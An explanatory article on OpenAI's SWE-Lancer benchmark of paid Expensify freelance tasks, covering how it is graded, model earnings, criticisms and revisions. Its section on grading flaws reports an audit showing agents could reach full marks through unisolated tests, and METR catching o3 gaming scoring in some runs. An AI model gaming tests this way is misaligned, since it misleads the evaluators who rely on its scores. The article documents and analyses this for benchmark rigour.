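# OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark: AI models on paid freelance software tasks

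## How SWE-Lancer works and what models earned in February 2025

On 18 February 2025, OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. In *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the leading language models could earn $1 million from real freelance software work. They collected more than 1,400 jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay, gave the same jobs to three models, and added up the prices of the jobs each model got right. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, about $403,000, according to Engineering Enablement's *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*.

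The models' earnings are hypothetical. OpenAI ran the models on old freelance jobs and credited each model with a job's original price whenever its answer passed.

Most earlier tests of coding ability were much simpler than this kind of work. Some only required models to write a single function, and TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025) notes that the best models had already come close to full marks on those. SWE-bench was closer to it. Epoch AI describes it as 2,294 issues (reports of faults or requests for changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 issues that people checked by hand, because some of the originals had vague descriptions or tests that marked correct answers wrong. OpenAI's researchers thought even this was too simple, arguing that working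 engineers "must reason about complex inter-codebase interactions and tradeoffs" (quoted in Crouse, *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research*, 2025).

### Where the tasks came from

All the jobs in SWE-Lancer involve open-source expense-management software made by Expensify, which has about 12 million customers. When the company wants a bug fixed or a feature added, it publishes the task and advertises it on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, as Discover Magazine's *Can AI Coding Systems Earn USD1 Million as Freelancers* explains. OpenAI used 1,488 of these tasks in the benchmark.

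The tasks pay from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. The $50 figure is OpenAI's own, though some reports give $250 as the lowest price. Mishra (2025), in *OpenAI's SWE-Lancer Benchmark*, lists examples including a $250 job to stop the app from sending the same request twice and a $16,000 job to add video playback on several platforms. The work takes anywhere from about 15 minutes for the smallest fixes to weeks for the largest features.

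Drawing tasks from a single app limits the benchmark, as Mishra also notes. Infrastructure work hardly appears, and freelance jobs tend to be more self-contained than an employed engineer's usual work. A high score would be stronger evidence about jobs like Expensify's than about software work in general.

OpenAI made two types of task from this material. In a coding task, which OpenAI calls "IC SWE" (IC stands for individual contributor), the model must change the code itself. In a manager task, the model picks the best of several freelancers' proposals for fixing an issue. The 764 coding tasks are worth $414,775 and the 724 manager tasks are worth $585,225, so manager tasks make up about 59% of the $1 million total.

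### A coding task, step by step

The Decoder describes one $1,000 job in the set, which was to fix a bug that made a user's avatar differ between pages of the app. For a job like this, the model receives the text of the issue, including the steps to reproduce the bug and the behaviour Expensify wanted. It also receives the codebase as it stood just before the freelancer's fix. It can search and read the files, and then it submits a patch, a set of changes to the code.

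The model lacks some things that a freelancer would have. It gets only text, without the screenshots or videos that often come with a bug report, and it cannot ask the client what a sentence means. It also works in a sealed software container, with no access to the internet or GitHub. Kowatek's *AI can fix bugs—but can’t find them*, a repost of a VentureBeat article, quotes the researchers' explanation that the real fix is public and a model with a connection could copy it.

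The grader then applies the patch to the old code and runs tests that the model has never seen. These end-to-end tests use Playwright, an open-source tool for controlling a browser, to operate the whole application as a user would. For the avatar job, the tests log in, upload profile pictures and go through interactions between accounts. The model earns the full $1,000 if every test passes and nothing if any test fails.

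SWE-bench Verified relies on unit tests instead. A unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation, such as whether a function returns the right number for a given input. Unit tests are easy to run, and open-source projects usually have plenty of them already. But a patch can pass a narrow test and still leave the app broken for its users, and TechTalks says OpenAI chose end-to-end tests to prevent such shortcuts. End-to-end tests are expensive to make. According to Engineering Enablement, OpenAI paid 100 professional engineers to write and verify them, and each test went through three reviews. Critics have since questioned whether the tests are as sound as that effort suggests.

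### A manager task, step by step

Here the model chooses among proposals for fixing an issue and writes no code. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety and capability report for that release, the model receives several proposals copied from the original online discussion, the codebase from before the fix, and an instruction to pick the best proposal. It can look through the code before deciding. Its answer counts as right only if it matches the original hiring manager's choice.

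The differences between proposals can be subtle. The Decoder gives the example of a feature for inserting images on iPhones, where the proposals differed in how they handled clipboard formats, how often they would ask the user for permission, and how closely they followed Apple's usual behaviour. Sometimes more than one proposal would work, and which is better depends on the rest of the codebase. One manager's decision may therefore not be a reliable standard. OpenAI had experienced engineers review the decisions separately, and Mishra reports that they agreed with the original choices 99% of the time.

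The payout on a manager task is the amount paid to the freelancer who did the job, not a manager's wage for the time spent reviewing. A model that picks the right plan for a $1,000 repair therefore earns the full $1,000, even if it could not have made the repair itself.

### Counting tasks and counting dollars

OpenAI reports two numbers for each model. The pass rate is the share of tasks passed, with each task counting the same. When the model has one attempt at each task, the usual name for this is pass@1. The other number is the money earned, and dividing it by the money on offer gives a dollar-weighted score:

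dollar-weighted score = payouts of the tasks passed ÷ payouts of all tasks

A model's pass rate can differ widely from its dollar-weighted score, the share of the total money it earns. Suppose a test has nine tasks worth $250 each and one worth $8,000, for a total of $10,250. A model that passes only the nine small tasks has a pass rate of 90% but earns $2,250, or 22% of the money. A model that passes only the large task has a pass rate of 10% and a dollar-weighted score of 78%.

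The most expensive SWE-Lancer task pays as much as 640 of the cheapest, so a few expensive tasks can change a model's total earnings considerably. OpenAI warns that even pass rates may vary significantly from one run to the next.

### The first results

OpenAI kept part of the benchmark private and released the rest as SWE-Lancer Diamond. Manifold's prediction market *Will SotA on SWE-Lancer (Diamond) reach 400K USD (80%) in 2025?* lists 502 Diamond tasks at release, 237 of them coding tasks and 265 manager tasks, with payouts totaling $500,800. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned $208,050 of that, or 41.5%. OpenAI made the set smaller in July 2025.

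The table shows the first results for all three models. Claude's pass rates come from The Decoder, and GPT-4o's come from *SWE-Lancer*, Inspect Evals' documentation of a public version of the test. The dollar totals come from Engineering Enablement and TechTalks.

| Model | Coding tasks passed (Diamond) | Manager tasks passed (Diamond) | Earned on the full set, of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 26.2% | 44.9% | about $403,000 |
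| o1 (OpenAI) | 16.5% | just under 44% | $380,000 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 37.0% | $304,000 |

Engineering Enablement gives the 16.5% for o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It doesn't name the type of task, but the figure fits OpenAI's later statements about o1's coding score. The manager figure for o1 is an inference from OpenAI's remark that a newer model, with 44%, did slightly better than o1.

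Models have since far exceeded these figures. At the time, the results surprised people mainly because a competitor's model had beaten OpenAI's on a test OpenAI created.

### How much of the money came from writing code

GPT-4o passed less than a third as many coding tasks as Claude on Diamond, but it earned three quarters as much money on the full set. This is mostly because the three models' results were much closer on the manager tasks, which account for the larger share of the payouts.

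OpenAI published the split between coding and manager tasks for one model, GPT-4.5, which came out on 27 February 2025. It passed 20% of the coding tasks on Diamond, earning $41,625, and 44% of the manager tasks, earning $144,500. The manager tasks, which involve choosing among other people's proposals, made up 78% of its earnings.

Claude's split was probably similar. According to Engineering Enablement, it passed 21.1% of coding tasks and 47% of manager tasks on the full set. At the average payout for each type, it would have earned about $88,000 from coding tasks and $275,000 from manager tasks, making the manager share roughly three quarters. This estimate is rough. The total is some $40,000 less than Claude actually earned, so the tasks it passed must have paid somewhat more than average.

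It makes sense that models did better at choosing proposals than at writing code. Judging a finished plan is usually easier than producing one, as TechTalks remarks, and a manager task can also be passed by luck. A model picking at random from four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, while a random patch would never pass a browser test. The coding tasks are therefore the better guide to whether a model could have done the freelancer's job, and the best of the three models failed about three-quarters of them.

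### Where the models went wrong

Pass rates on the coding tasks varied by type of work, according to Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*. Claude passed 28.4% of the bug fixes, o1 19.2% and GPT-4o 9.6%. New features were harder, with Claude passing 14.3% and GPT-4o none. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o was widest on tasks involving the user interface, where Claude passed 31.7% and GPT-4o 2.4%. No model made significant progress on tasks about system-wide quality and reliability.

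OpenAI's researchers also read through the attempts and reported that the models found faulty code quickly but failed to trace the fault to its cause. The models searched the whole codebase for keywords and reached the relevant file and function, often much faster than a person would. They then repaired what they had found and stopped, although the cause lay deeper or ran through several files. The paper, as quoted by Kowatek, says that models "fail to root cause, resulting in partial or flawed solutions". It also says that they rarely missed the right file, although ITPro's coverage gives this as a frequent reason for failure.

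ITPro's *‘Frontier models are still unable to solve the majority of tasks’* gives an example of partial solutions, in which all three models worked on the same interface bug. GPT-4o did not fix even the basic problem. The o1 model fixed that but missed a range of related problems. Claude found the root cause and repaired the bug, but its patch did not cover every case and failed the end-to-end tests. All three models earned nothing, although a reviewer would probably not have rated their patches equally.

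The researchers also noticed that the models seldom tried to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it, which is where a careful engineer would normally start. OpenAI had given the models a "user tool" that operates the app, which let them reproduce bugs and check the effect of their changes. TechTalks reports that o1 did better with the tool than without it.

OpenAI also raised o1's pass rate from 9.3% to 16.5% by having it reason more before answering. Allowing seven attempts per task instead of one raised the rate to 46.5%. Engineering Enablement takes this as a sign that the models may already have been able to solve many more of the problems but failed in the execution. That may be right, but the 46.5% overstates how well o1 would do as a freelancer, because a task counts as passed if any of the seven patches passes the hidden tests. A client would receive seven patches, most of them wrong,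 and would have to find one that works. OpenAI's own conclusion about Claude was that "higher reliability is needed for trustworthy deployment".

Claude led for a week, until OpenAI published results for deep research, its new agent for long research tasks, in the *Deep research System Card* on 25 February. The agent passed 46 to 49% of the coding tasks on Diamond with one attempt each, nearly three times o1's rate, and 47 to 51% of the manager tasks. The gain was almost entirely in writing code, where the first three models had been weakest. Because the Expensify fixes are public, OpenAI compared versions of the agent with and without web access. Browsing helped little, and slightly lowered the score on coding tasks, so copying from the web does not explain the gain.

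## Objections to the grading and the July 2025 revision

A SWE-Lancer score can be too low if a model fails because it lacked something the freelancer had or because a faulty test rejected a good patch, and too high if a model can pass without fixing the problem. Critics raised both complaints within five months of the release, and in July 2025 OpenAI published a revised set of tasks. The revision removed one cause of unreliable scores, but OpenAI's notes on it do not mention the most serious flaw critics had found.

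### Information the models lacked

Soon after the release, one reviewer read some of the public tasks and concluded that the setup was unfair to the models. The main complaint was that the models received only the issue itself, without the comments, where people often discuss a problem before anyone writes code. In the three issues the reviewer sampled, the comments included design work describing how to build the solution, which a freelancer who took the job could have read.

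The reviewer also reported that 75% of the issues had screenshots or videos, in the issue itself or in the comments, which the text-only models could not see. The user tool gave them only a text log, so a model fixing a misplaced button could not look at the result.

Three issues, out of the 237 coding tasks then public, are too few to show how often the comments contain a design. The 75% figure must come from a larger count, since no share of three issues equals 75%, but the reviewer did not say how large. The complaint about images is sound, though, and Mishra lists the text-only format among the benchmark's acknowledged limitations. OpenAI's original code included a script for downloading the videos attached to an issue, for use with models that accept video. The script appears in a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

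A model given all the comments could find the winning plan among them, because freelancers post their proposals in the same discussion. A fairer test might include only the comments written before the first proposal.

Nobody has measured how much the missing material lowered the first scores, but many tasks can be solved without it. A version of OpenAI's o3 model later passed 55% of the coding tasks, working from the issue text and the codebase. That version could browse the web, where the discussions are public, but OpenAI inspected its models' attempts by hand and found that they did not search for solutions to particular tasks.

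### Tests that can reject good work

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to audit ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. SWE-Lancer met two of the four grading criteria that applied to it, because engineers had checked the tests by hand and the tests covered a user's whole path through the app. It failed another because OpenAI had not measured the quality of the tests objectively, for example by calculating how much of the code they exercise.

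The remaining failure concerned time limits. Each test step has a fixed time limit, so a correct patch can fail on a slow machine but might pass on the next run. Inspect Evals warns of a bug in its version of the benchmark that could cause such slowdowns. Some programs do not shut down completely after a coding task, and the computer's memory gradually fills up.

There is little direct evidence of faulty tests. Ecosyste.ms counted 24 open issue reports in OpenAI's repository in early April 2025, but such a count can include reports unrelated to the tests, such as installation trouble. Inspect Evals provides better evidence. Its maintainers found problems with three of the 198 coding tasks in the revised set and excluded them, leaving 195. They don't explain the problems, which may have raised or lowered models' scores.

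Three bad tasks out of 198 would move a pass rate by 1.5 percentage points at most. However, these three had passed OpenAI's reviews and its July revision, so there may be others. Checking by hand does not guarantee that tasks are sound. Engineers had also checked SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes two major problems with that set.

### Full marks without the work

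Zhu and colleagues' most serious finding was that SWE-Lancer's tests were not fully isolated from the agent, so an agent could have scored 100% without doing any of the work.

By contrast, OpenAI (2025) states in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published on 16 April, that models cannot access the end-to-end tests during the evaluation. The company kept this statement when it revised the card on 28 July, after the audit.

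Both accounts may be right, because they may describe different software. Zhu and colleagues examined the code that OpenAI had released publicly. The scores in OpenAI's paper came from an internal scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI cautions in its instructions for the public code that the public and internal versions may not be identical.

There is no evidence that the flaw affected a published score. Zhu and colleagues showed that a model could exploit it but did not report any model doing so. They re-examined existing solutions to KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, and estimated that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points, but they made no such estimate for SWE-Lancer. Routine cheating also seems unlikely, since a model that regularly exploited the flaw would have scored close to 100%, far above o3's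 55%.

Occasional cheating is harder to rule out. METR, a research nonprofit, tested o3 before its release and caught it trying to game the scoring in about 1% of attempts at METR's own tasks. On one of those tasks, the model's cheating succeeded in 5 of 24 runs.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. The company released its revised tasks in the same month as the audit, but it did not mention isolating the tests in its notes on the changes. Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to later versions. Until someone checks, confirming a very high score from the public code would require reading the model's patches.

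A model could also score too high without cheating. The early reviewer thought the tests looked decent but not very robust, and expected models to pass some with poor fixes. The reviewer also saw signs that Expensify picks unusually self-contained issues for freelancers. In one discussion, someone asked whether the problem was contained enough for an external contractor.

### What changed in July 2025

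OpenAI released the revised version of SWE-Lancer Diamond on 17 July. The main technical change is that the benchmark no longer needs an internet connection while it runs. In an update to their announcement, Miserendino and colleagues call the connection "a primary source of variability" in the models' performance.

The models were supposed to work offline, so the connection was probably mainly for the Expensify app, though OpenAI does not explain its purpose. The original settings file had a space for an account with Pusher, a hosted messaging service, so the app seems to have relied on outside services during the tests. If one of them was slow or unavailable, a correct patch could fail. The auditors appear to have missed this, since they gave SWE-Lancer full marks for needing no external services.

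OpenAI also cut the number of coding tasks from 237 to 198 and left the number of manager tasks at 265. The total payout fell from $500,800 to $453,800. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models choose between proposals, gives the value of each part of the revised set. The February values in the table are based on the assumption that manager task prices did not change.

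| SWE-Lancer Diamond | February 2025 | July 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 237, worth about $236,300 | 198, worth $189,300 |
| Manager tasks | 265, worth about $264,500 | 265, worth $264,500 |
| Total payout | $500,800 | $453,800 |

If the other prices also stayed the same, the 39 dropped tasks were worth $47,000, or about $1,200 each, somewhat more than the average of about $960 for the remaining coding tasks. OpenAI does not say why it dropped these tasks. Some may have been impossible to run without an internet connection.

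Removing tasks can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. GPT-4.5's 20% in February meant it passed about 47 of the 237 coding tasks. If it had failed all 39 tasks that OpenAI later dropped, the same 47 passes would give it 24% on the new set.

A score labelled only "SWE-Lancer" could refer to the original 237 tasks, the revised 198, or SWELancer-Lite, a smaller set of 174 tasks worth more than $1,000 each that OpenAI included in its first public code. Inspect Evals lists GPT-4o's score of 8.0% next to the revised count of 198 tasks, although the model earned it on the original 237.

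### Two explanations for o4-mini's score

OpenAI reran its models on the new tasks and updated the o3 and o4-mini system card. In April it had given each model one attempt per problem, whereas the July results are averages of three runs.

Averaging several runs reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. If a model had an even chance of passing each of the 198 coding tasks, independently of the others, its pass rate in a single run would typically fall within about 3.6 percentage points of its long-run average. Averaging three runs would reduce this margin to about 2.1 points. Earnings vary more than pass rates. An outage that hit many tasks at once would also have made the original results less stable than this calculation implies.

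The update also changed OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini's unusually low score on manager tasks. In April, o4-mini earned $56,375 from coding tasks but at most $14,250 from manager tasks, far less than any other model earned from manager tasks. OpenAI wrote then that o4-mini often misidentified the cause of a bug and therefore failed to choose the proposal that fixed it most fully. In July, OpenAI wrote instead that the o4-mini models did not follow the required format for submitting an answer, and that they might do better with more help. The revised card also dropped a remark from the April paragraph that all the models did better on manager tasks than on coding tasks.

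A model that misunderstands bugs would make a poor technical manager, but if a model picks a good proposal and submits its answer in the wrong format, a clearer instruction or a program that accepts more formats might solve the problem.

Random guessing provides a baseline for judging between them. Tan and colleagues report that 39 of the manager tasks have two proposals to choose from, 61 have three, 36 have four, 57 have five and 72 have six or more. A model that picked at random would get about 72 of the 265 tasks right, or 27%, and slightly fewer if many tasks have more than six proposals. Yet o4-mini earned only about 5% of the money on offer.

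Payouts differ between tasks, so random picking would not earn exactly 27% of the money. But misdiagnosed bugs can hardly explain a result so far below chance, while a model that submitted many unreadable answers could easily do that badly. The July explanation is therefore much more convincing, even for the April result, and the original score is weak evidence of how well o4-mini judges proposals.

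### When more than one proposal is good

Even a correctly formatted answer earns nothing if the original manager chose a different proposal. The engineers who agreed with 99% of the managers' choices may still have thought another proposal would work just as well.

Tan and colleagues studied how such choices are made. Following SWE-Lancer's method, they collected 2,852 GitHub issues that each had at least two competing proposals. Two of the researchers read the discussions for a sample of 339 issues and recorded the main reason for each decision. These decisions are similar to those in the benchmark but are not its own tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how sound its answer key is.

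Most of the reasons were technical. In 145 cases the project's maintainers chose the safer proposal, most often because it was a small change they could easily check. In another 99 they preferred the more thorough fix. A good engineer could reach many of these decisions from the code and the proposals alone.

In 14 cases, or 4%, the maintainers considered the proposals about equally acceptable and chose the one they could deliver faster. A model that picks the other good proposal on such a task earns nothing. Another 26 decisions, about 8%, depended on which proposal better matched the product's intended design. A model may have no way to determine what the company intended if the issue and the code don't include that information.

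If the benchmark's tasks are similar, even an excellent engineer who doesn't know Expensify's plans might get about a tenth of the answers wrong, missing half of the ties and most of the product decisions. The true figure could be higher because the researchers recorded only the main reason for each choice, and when a maintainer preferred the smaller of two changes, the larger one may also have fixed the bug.

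This is a flaw in the answer key, but it explains only a small part of the models' errors. Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the original choice on 47% of the manager tasks when it could look through the code and 44% when it could not. Ambiguous tasks might explain about 10 percentage points of the shortfall, leaving more than 40 unexplained.

Their own model did better, although it was much smaller. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, on past decisions by maintainers. It matched 35% of the managers' choices before training and 53% afterwards, without access to the code. The training may have improved its judgement of software in general, or it may have taught the model what maintainers on such projects tend to prefer. Scores on the manager tasks can't distinguish between the two, because answers are graded only against the original manager's choice.

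## Dollars earned compared with SWE-bench scores

Even with perfect grading, a dollar total would be hard to interpret because it depends on which jobs a model gets right, how many it gets right, and how Expensify priced them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (7 August 2025) includes a table that lists earnings on SWE-Lancer's coding tasks next to SWE-bench Verified scores for the same models.

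### The August 2025 results

Tan and colleagues value the 198 coding tasks in the revised set at $189,300, so earnings can be converted into dollar-weighted scores. The conversion works for o3, whose $86,000 in earnings matches the revised system card, and for the GPT-5 models, which OpenAI also tested on the revised set.

The earnings figures for GPT-4.1 are less certain. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, before the revision, and the August table repeats its SWE-bench score of 54.6% from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. OpenAI may also have reused the model's earnings from before the revision. The original coding tasks were worth about $236,300, so the figures below for the GPT-4.1 models are ranges. "Mini" and "nano" are smaller versions of a model.

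| Model | Earned on coding tasks | Share of the money | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $112,000 | 59% | 74.9% |
| o3 | $86,000 | 45% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | $75,000 | 40% | 71.0% |
| o4-mini | $66,000 | 35% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | $49,000 | 26% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | $34,000 | 14–18% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $31,000 | 13–16% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $9,000 | 4–5% | not given |

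Seven of the models have both a SWE-Lancer earnings figure and a SWE-bench score. The two measures rank them in the same order, except that o3 and GPT-5 mini swap places. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, is about 0.96. A high correlation is expected here because the models range from very weak to very strong, and almost any two coding tests would agree on most of the order.

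The gap between two models can be very different on SWE-bench and in SWE-Lancer earnings. o3 scored one percentage point higher than o4-mini on SWE-bench, or about five of the 477 issues OpenAI ran, but earned 30% more on SWE-Lancer. GPT-4.1 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.1 mini on SWE-bench but earned only 10% more. GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 had nearly the same SWE-bench score, but GPT-5 nano earned 44% more.

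### Difficulty and chance

We would expect some of this if SWE-Lancer were simply the harder test, because scores bunch together near the top when strong models take an easy test and near the bottom when weak models take a hard one.

But the mismatches are too large for difficulty alone to explain. On SWE-bench, GPT-4.1's odds of success (its successes divided by its failures) were 3.9 times those of GPT-4.1 mini. If SWE-Lancer tested the same skill at a higher level, the ratio should be similar, and GPT-4.1 mini should have earned about $10,000. It earned $31,000. The same calculation, starting from o3's earnings, gives about $84,000 for o4-mini, which earned $66,000. These estimates are rough because they treat the share of money earned as a pass rate.

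Chance could explain part of the mismatch, since SWE-Lancer results vary between runs. The $3,000 difference in earnings between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini could come from one or two medium-sized jobs.

### The effect of dollar weighting

OpenAI's revised results for o3 isolate the effect of prices because they compare two versions of the model on the same tasks with the same tests. One version could browse the web and was "helpful-only", meaning that OpenAI had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. It had the highest pass rate of the models compared, 55%, and earned $76,250. The release version, which could not browse, had a lower pass rate but earned $86,100, 13% more.

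Weighting by price can therefore reverse the order of two models. One large feature could account for the $10,000 difference, so the release version was not necessarily better at valuable work in general.

The helpful-only results also show roughly how much weighting tasks by price lowers a score. According to OpenAI, the helpful-only o3 scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified. With browsing, it passed 55% of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks and earned 40% of the available money. About half of the drop from 71% to 40% comes from the lower pass rate on SWE-Lancer, and the rest comes from the weighting.

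Models can also rank differently on the two benchmarks when SWE-Lancer is scored by pass rate instead of dollars earned. In OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the GPT-5 models score highest on SWE-bench, but ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a browser, has the highest pass rate on SWE-Lancer's coding tasks.

The February results may also show a large drop when every task counts equally. Anthropic reported that an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.2% on SWE-Lancer's Diamond coding tasks, but OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether it tested the updated version.

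### Language, tests and familiar code

The rest of the gap could come from the programming language, the kind of application, the browser tests or the models' familiarity with SWE-bench's code. OpenAI's results do not cleanly separate these causes, but some of its other experiments help distinguish them.

The Python projects in SWE-bench include Django and matplotlib, which programmers use in their own code to build websites and draw charts. Expensify's app is a product for ordinary users, built with JavaScript, TypeScript and React Native, a framework for apps that run on several platforms. Many of its bugs concern what appears on the screen.

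The August table includes a third coding test, Aider polyglot, a set of short exercises in several programming languages. On that test o3 scored 79.6%, GPT-5 mini 71.6% and o4-mini 58.2%. The three models rank in the same order by SWE-Lancer earnings, and o3 leads o4-mini by a wide margin on both, although the Aider exercises involve neither prices nor Expensify's browser tests. SWE-bench is the exception for these three models, probably because the smaller ones are relatively good at the kind of Python work it contains. Aider results don't always match SWE-Lancer earnings, however, as GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5 nano on Aider but earned less on SWE-Lancer.

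Browser tests probably lower pass rates too. Grading the same patches with both browser tests and unit tests would measure the effect. This looks practical because the Expensify app already has an automated test suite, which takes about nine minutes to run in Inspect Evals' version of the benchmark. However, someone would still have to write unit tests for many of the individual bugs.

There is a serious possibility that models saw SWE-bench's issues or their solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes the Verified set as "increasingly contaminated". Expensify's fixes are also public, but projects like Django are much more widely used and discussed.

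OpenAI also tests models on code changes that its own employees made, using hidden unit tests to grade the results. The code is private, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. On this test, o3 passed 44% and o4-mini 39%, far below their SWE-bench scores of 69.1% and 68.1%. Grading with unit tests evidently does not guarantee high scores on unfamiliar code. This comparison doesn't show how much familiarity matters, because OpenAI's research code may also be harder to work on.

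### How Expensify set the payouts

In the o3 system card, OpenAI describes the dollar amounts as what freelancers were actually paid for solving each task. How much a payment indicates about a task depends on how Expensify set its prices.

Many bug fixes seem to have had a standard price. Roumy, an outside programmer, gives the rate as $250 per fix in *The Expensify Bot Trap*. CodeTriage, a site that sends open issues to volunteers, lists Expensify issues whose titles begin with $250 or $500. Under a standard price, a bug that takes 15 minutes to fix pays the same as one that takes a day.

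Expensify's article about its part in SWE-Lancer gives a range of prices but doesn't explain how the company chose them, or whether it raised the price of a job that stayed unsolved. If Expensify kept raising the price until someone proposed a good solution, a high payout would mean that other freelancers had found the job difficult or unattractive, whereas a price fixed at the start would reflect the company's guess about the work involved, or how badly it wanted the result.

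A freelancer's pay could also differ from the advertised price. Expensify's contributing guide once gave freelancers a 50% bonus if the company merged their fix into the app's code within three business days, and cut their pay by 50% if merging took more than six. A $250 bug could therefore pay $375 or $125, depending on the timing. An edit to the guide later removed this rule, but Expensify kept a 50% penalty for each regression, a new fault that a fix introduces.

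OpenAI's data may include some of these adjustments. In April, o4-mini earned $56,375 from coding tasks, which is not a multiple of $50, so at least one payout must have been an amount such as $125 or $375. If bonuses and penalties produced such amounts, those payouts reflect the freelancer's speed or care as well as the size of the job.

### What a manager task's price measures

Manager tasks are harder to price. According to Expensify's guide for new contributors, either a company engineer or a trusted contributor, called a Contributor+, reviews the freelancers' proposals. The regression penalty applies to Contributor+ reviewers as well as to freelancers, so Expensify evidently paid these reviewers by the job, but the guide does not give their rate.

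A Contributor+ also reviews the finished code, so even if reviewers earned as much as the freelancers, a model that only picks a proposal would receive full pay for part of the work.

The price of a manager task also doesn't seem to reflect how hard it is to choose the best proposal. GPT-4.5 passed 44% of the manager tasks in February but earned about 55% of the money attached to them, so it did better on the expensive ones. An expensive feature can take weeks to build even when the best proposal is obvious.

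### Prices as a guide to difficulty and value

The case for using prices is stronger for coding tasks. Mishra treats a task's price as reflecting its difficulty, and the $16,000 video feature was clearly more work than the $250 fix for duplicate requests.

Higher-paying tasks were also harder for o3, at least as a group. The version that passed 55% of the coding tasks solved about 109, which paid $700 on average. The roughly 89 tasks it failed paid about $1,270 on average.

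Prices also give some indication of what the work is worth, which a pass rate cannot. Expensify paid for these jobs itself and argues in its article that this lets researchers estimate how much freelance work AI could do. A payout is at least evidence that one customer thought the result was worth that much.

The main statistical problem is that a few high-paying jobs can sway the total earned. SWELancer-Lite, a smaller set of tasks worth more than $1,000 each, includes 61 coding tasks, according to Ecosyste.ms. If the other 176 coding tasks in the original Diamond set paid $500 on average, those 61 would account for about 63% of the total pay for coding tasks.

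A single $16,000 job would be worth 8.5% of the money in the revised coding set. A model with an even chance of completing it would earn either $16,000 or nothing from it in a single run. By comparison, one issue changes a SWE-bench score by about 0.2 percentage points. The $20,000 gap between o3 and o4-mini could come from dozens of small repairs or from one or two large features, and the totals alone don't show which.

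The price also covers much more than writing the patch. Expensify's freelancers must reproduce the bug, write a proposal, wait for the company to choose it, test the change on phones and the web, and respond to reviewers. Expensify pays them at least seven days after the fix reaches users, and later if it causes a regression. SWE-Lancer credits a model with the full price as soon as its patch passes the tests.

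Task prices also reflect competition. Expensify does not guarantee payment for time spent on a proposal it rejects, so the pay for one successful job may have to cover several unpaid attempts. A working fix is not enough to get paid either. Roumy reports submitting five fixes to Expensify, all of which a bot closed within minutes. A model's earnings on the benchmark therefore differ from the income someone could expect from using it to find freelance work.

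The payouts are real market prices, but they all come from one company, Expensify, buying work under one set of rules. Another business might pay more for the same repair because the fault costs it sales, or less because it can wait. Expensify's contributors live all over the world, and a $250 fee that attracts several good proposals in one country may attract none in another.

Expensify also decides which jobs outsiders can do. Its guide tells freelancers not to submit a proposal until an issue has the "Help Wanted" label, and the company fixes some bugs itself. This fits the early reviewer's impression that freelancers get unusually self-contained issues. Expensify would most likely keep jobs that depend on private systems or long experience with the company for its own engineers, and SWE-Lancer includes no payouts for such jobs.

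## Higher scores since late 2025 and what they say about paid work

Soon after publishing GPT-5's total of $112,000, OpenAI began giving SWE-Lancer results as percentages in its launch announcements. The first appeared in November 2025, and by February 2026 the score had reached 81.4%. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). Codex models are versions that OpenAI trained for programming, and "xhigh" is the setting that lets a model reason longest before it answers.

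| Model | Score published | Reasoning effort | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | high | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | xhigh | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | high | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | xhigh | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026 | xhigh | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | xhigh | 81.4% |

Scores rise steadily across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but that sequence leaves out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 79.9% in November, more than either of the later GPT-5.2 models. The best score rose by only 1.5 percentage points between November and February. That is a difference of about three tasks, which could be due to chance alone.

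OpenAI then seems to have dropped the test from its announcements. The coding table in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (March 2026) has scores for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but none for SWE-Lancer. The coding tables in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September) don't include it either. The model that scored 81.4% is now ten months old. GPT-5.5 beat it on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 82.7% to 77.3%, and a current model would probably do better on SWE-Lancer too.

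### From dollars to percentages

OpenAI doesn't label the percentages in these tables. They are most likely pass rates, which its system cards had reported since February 2025.

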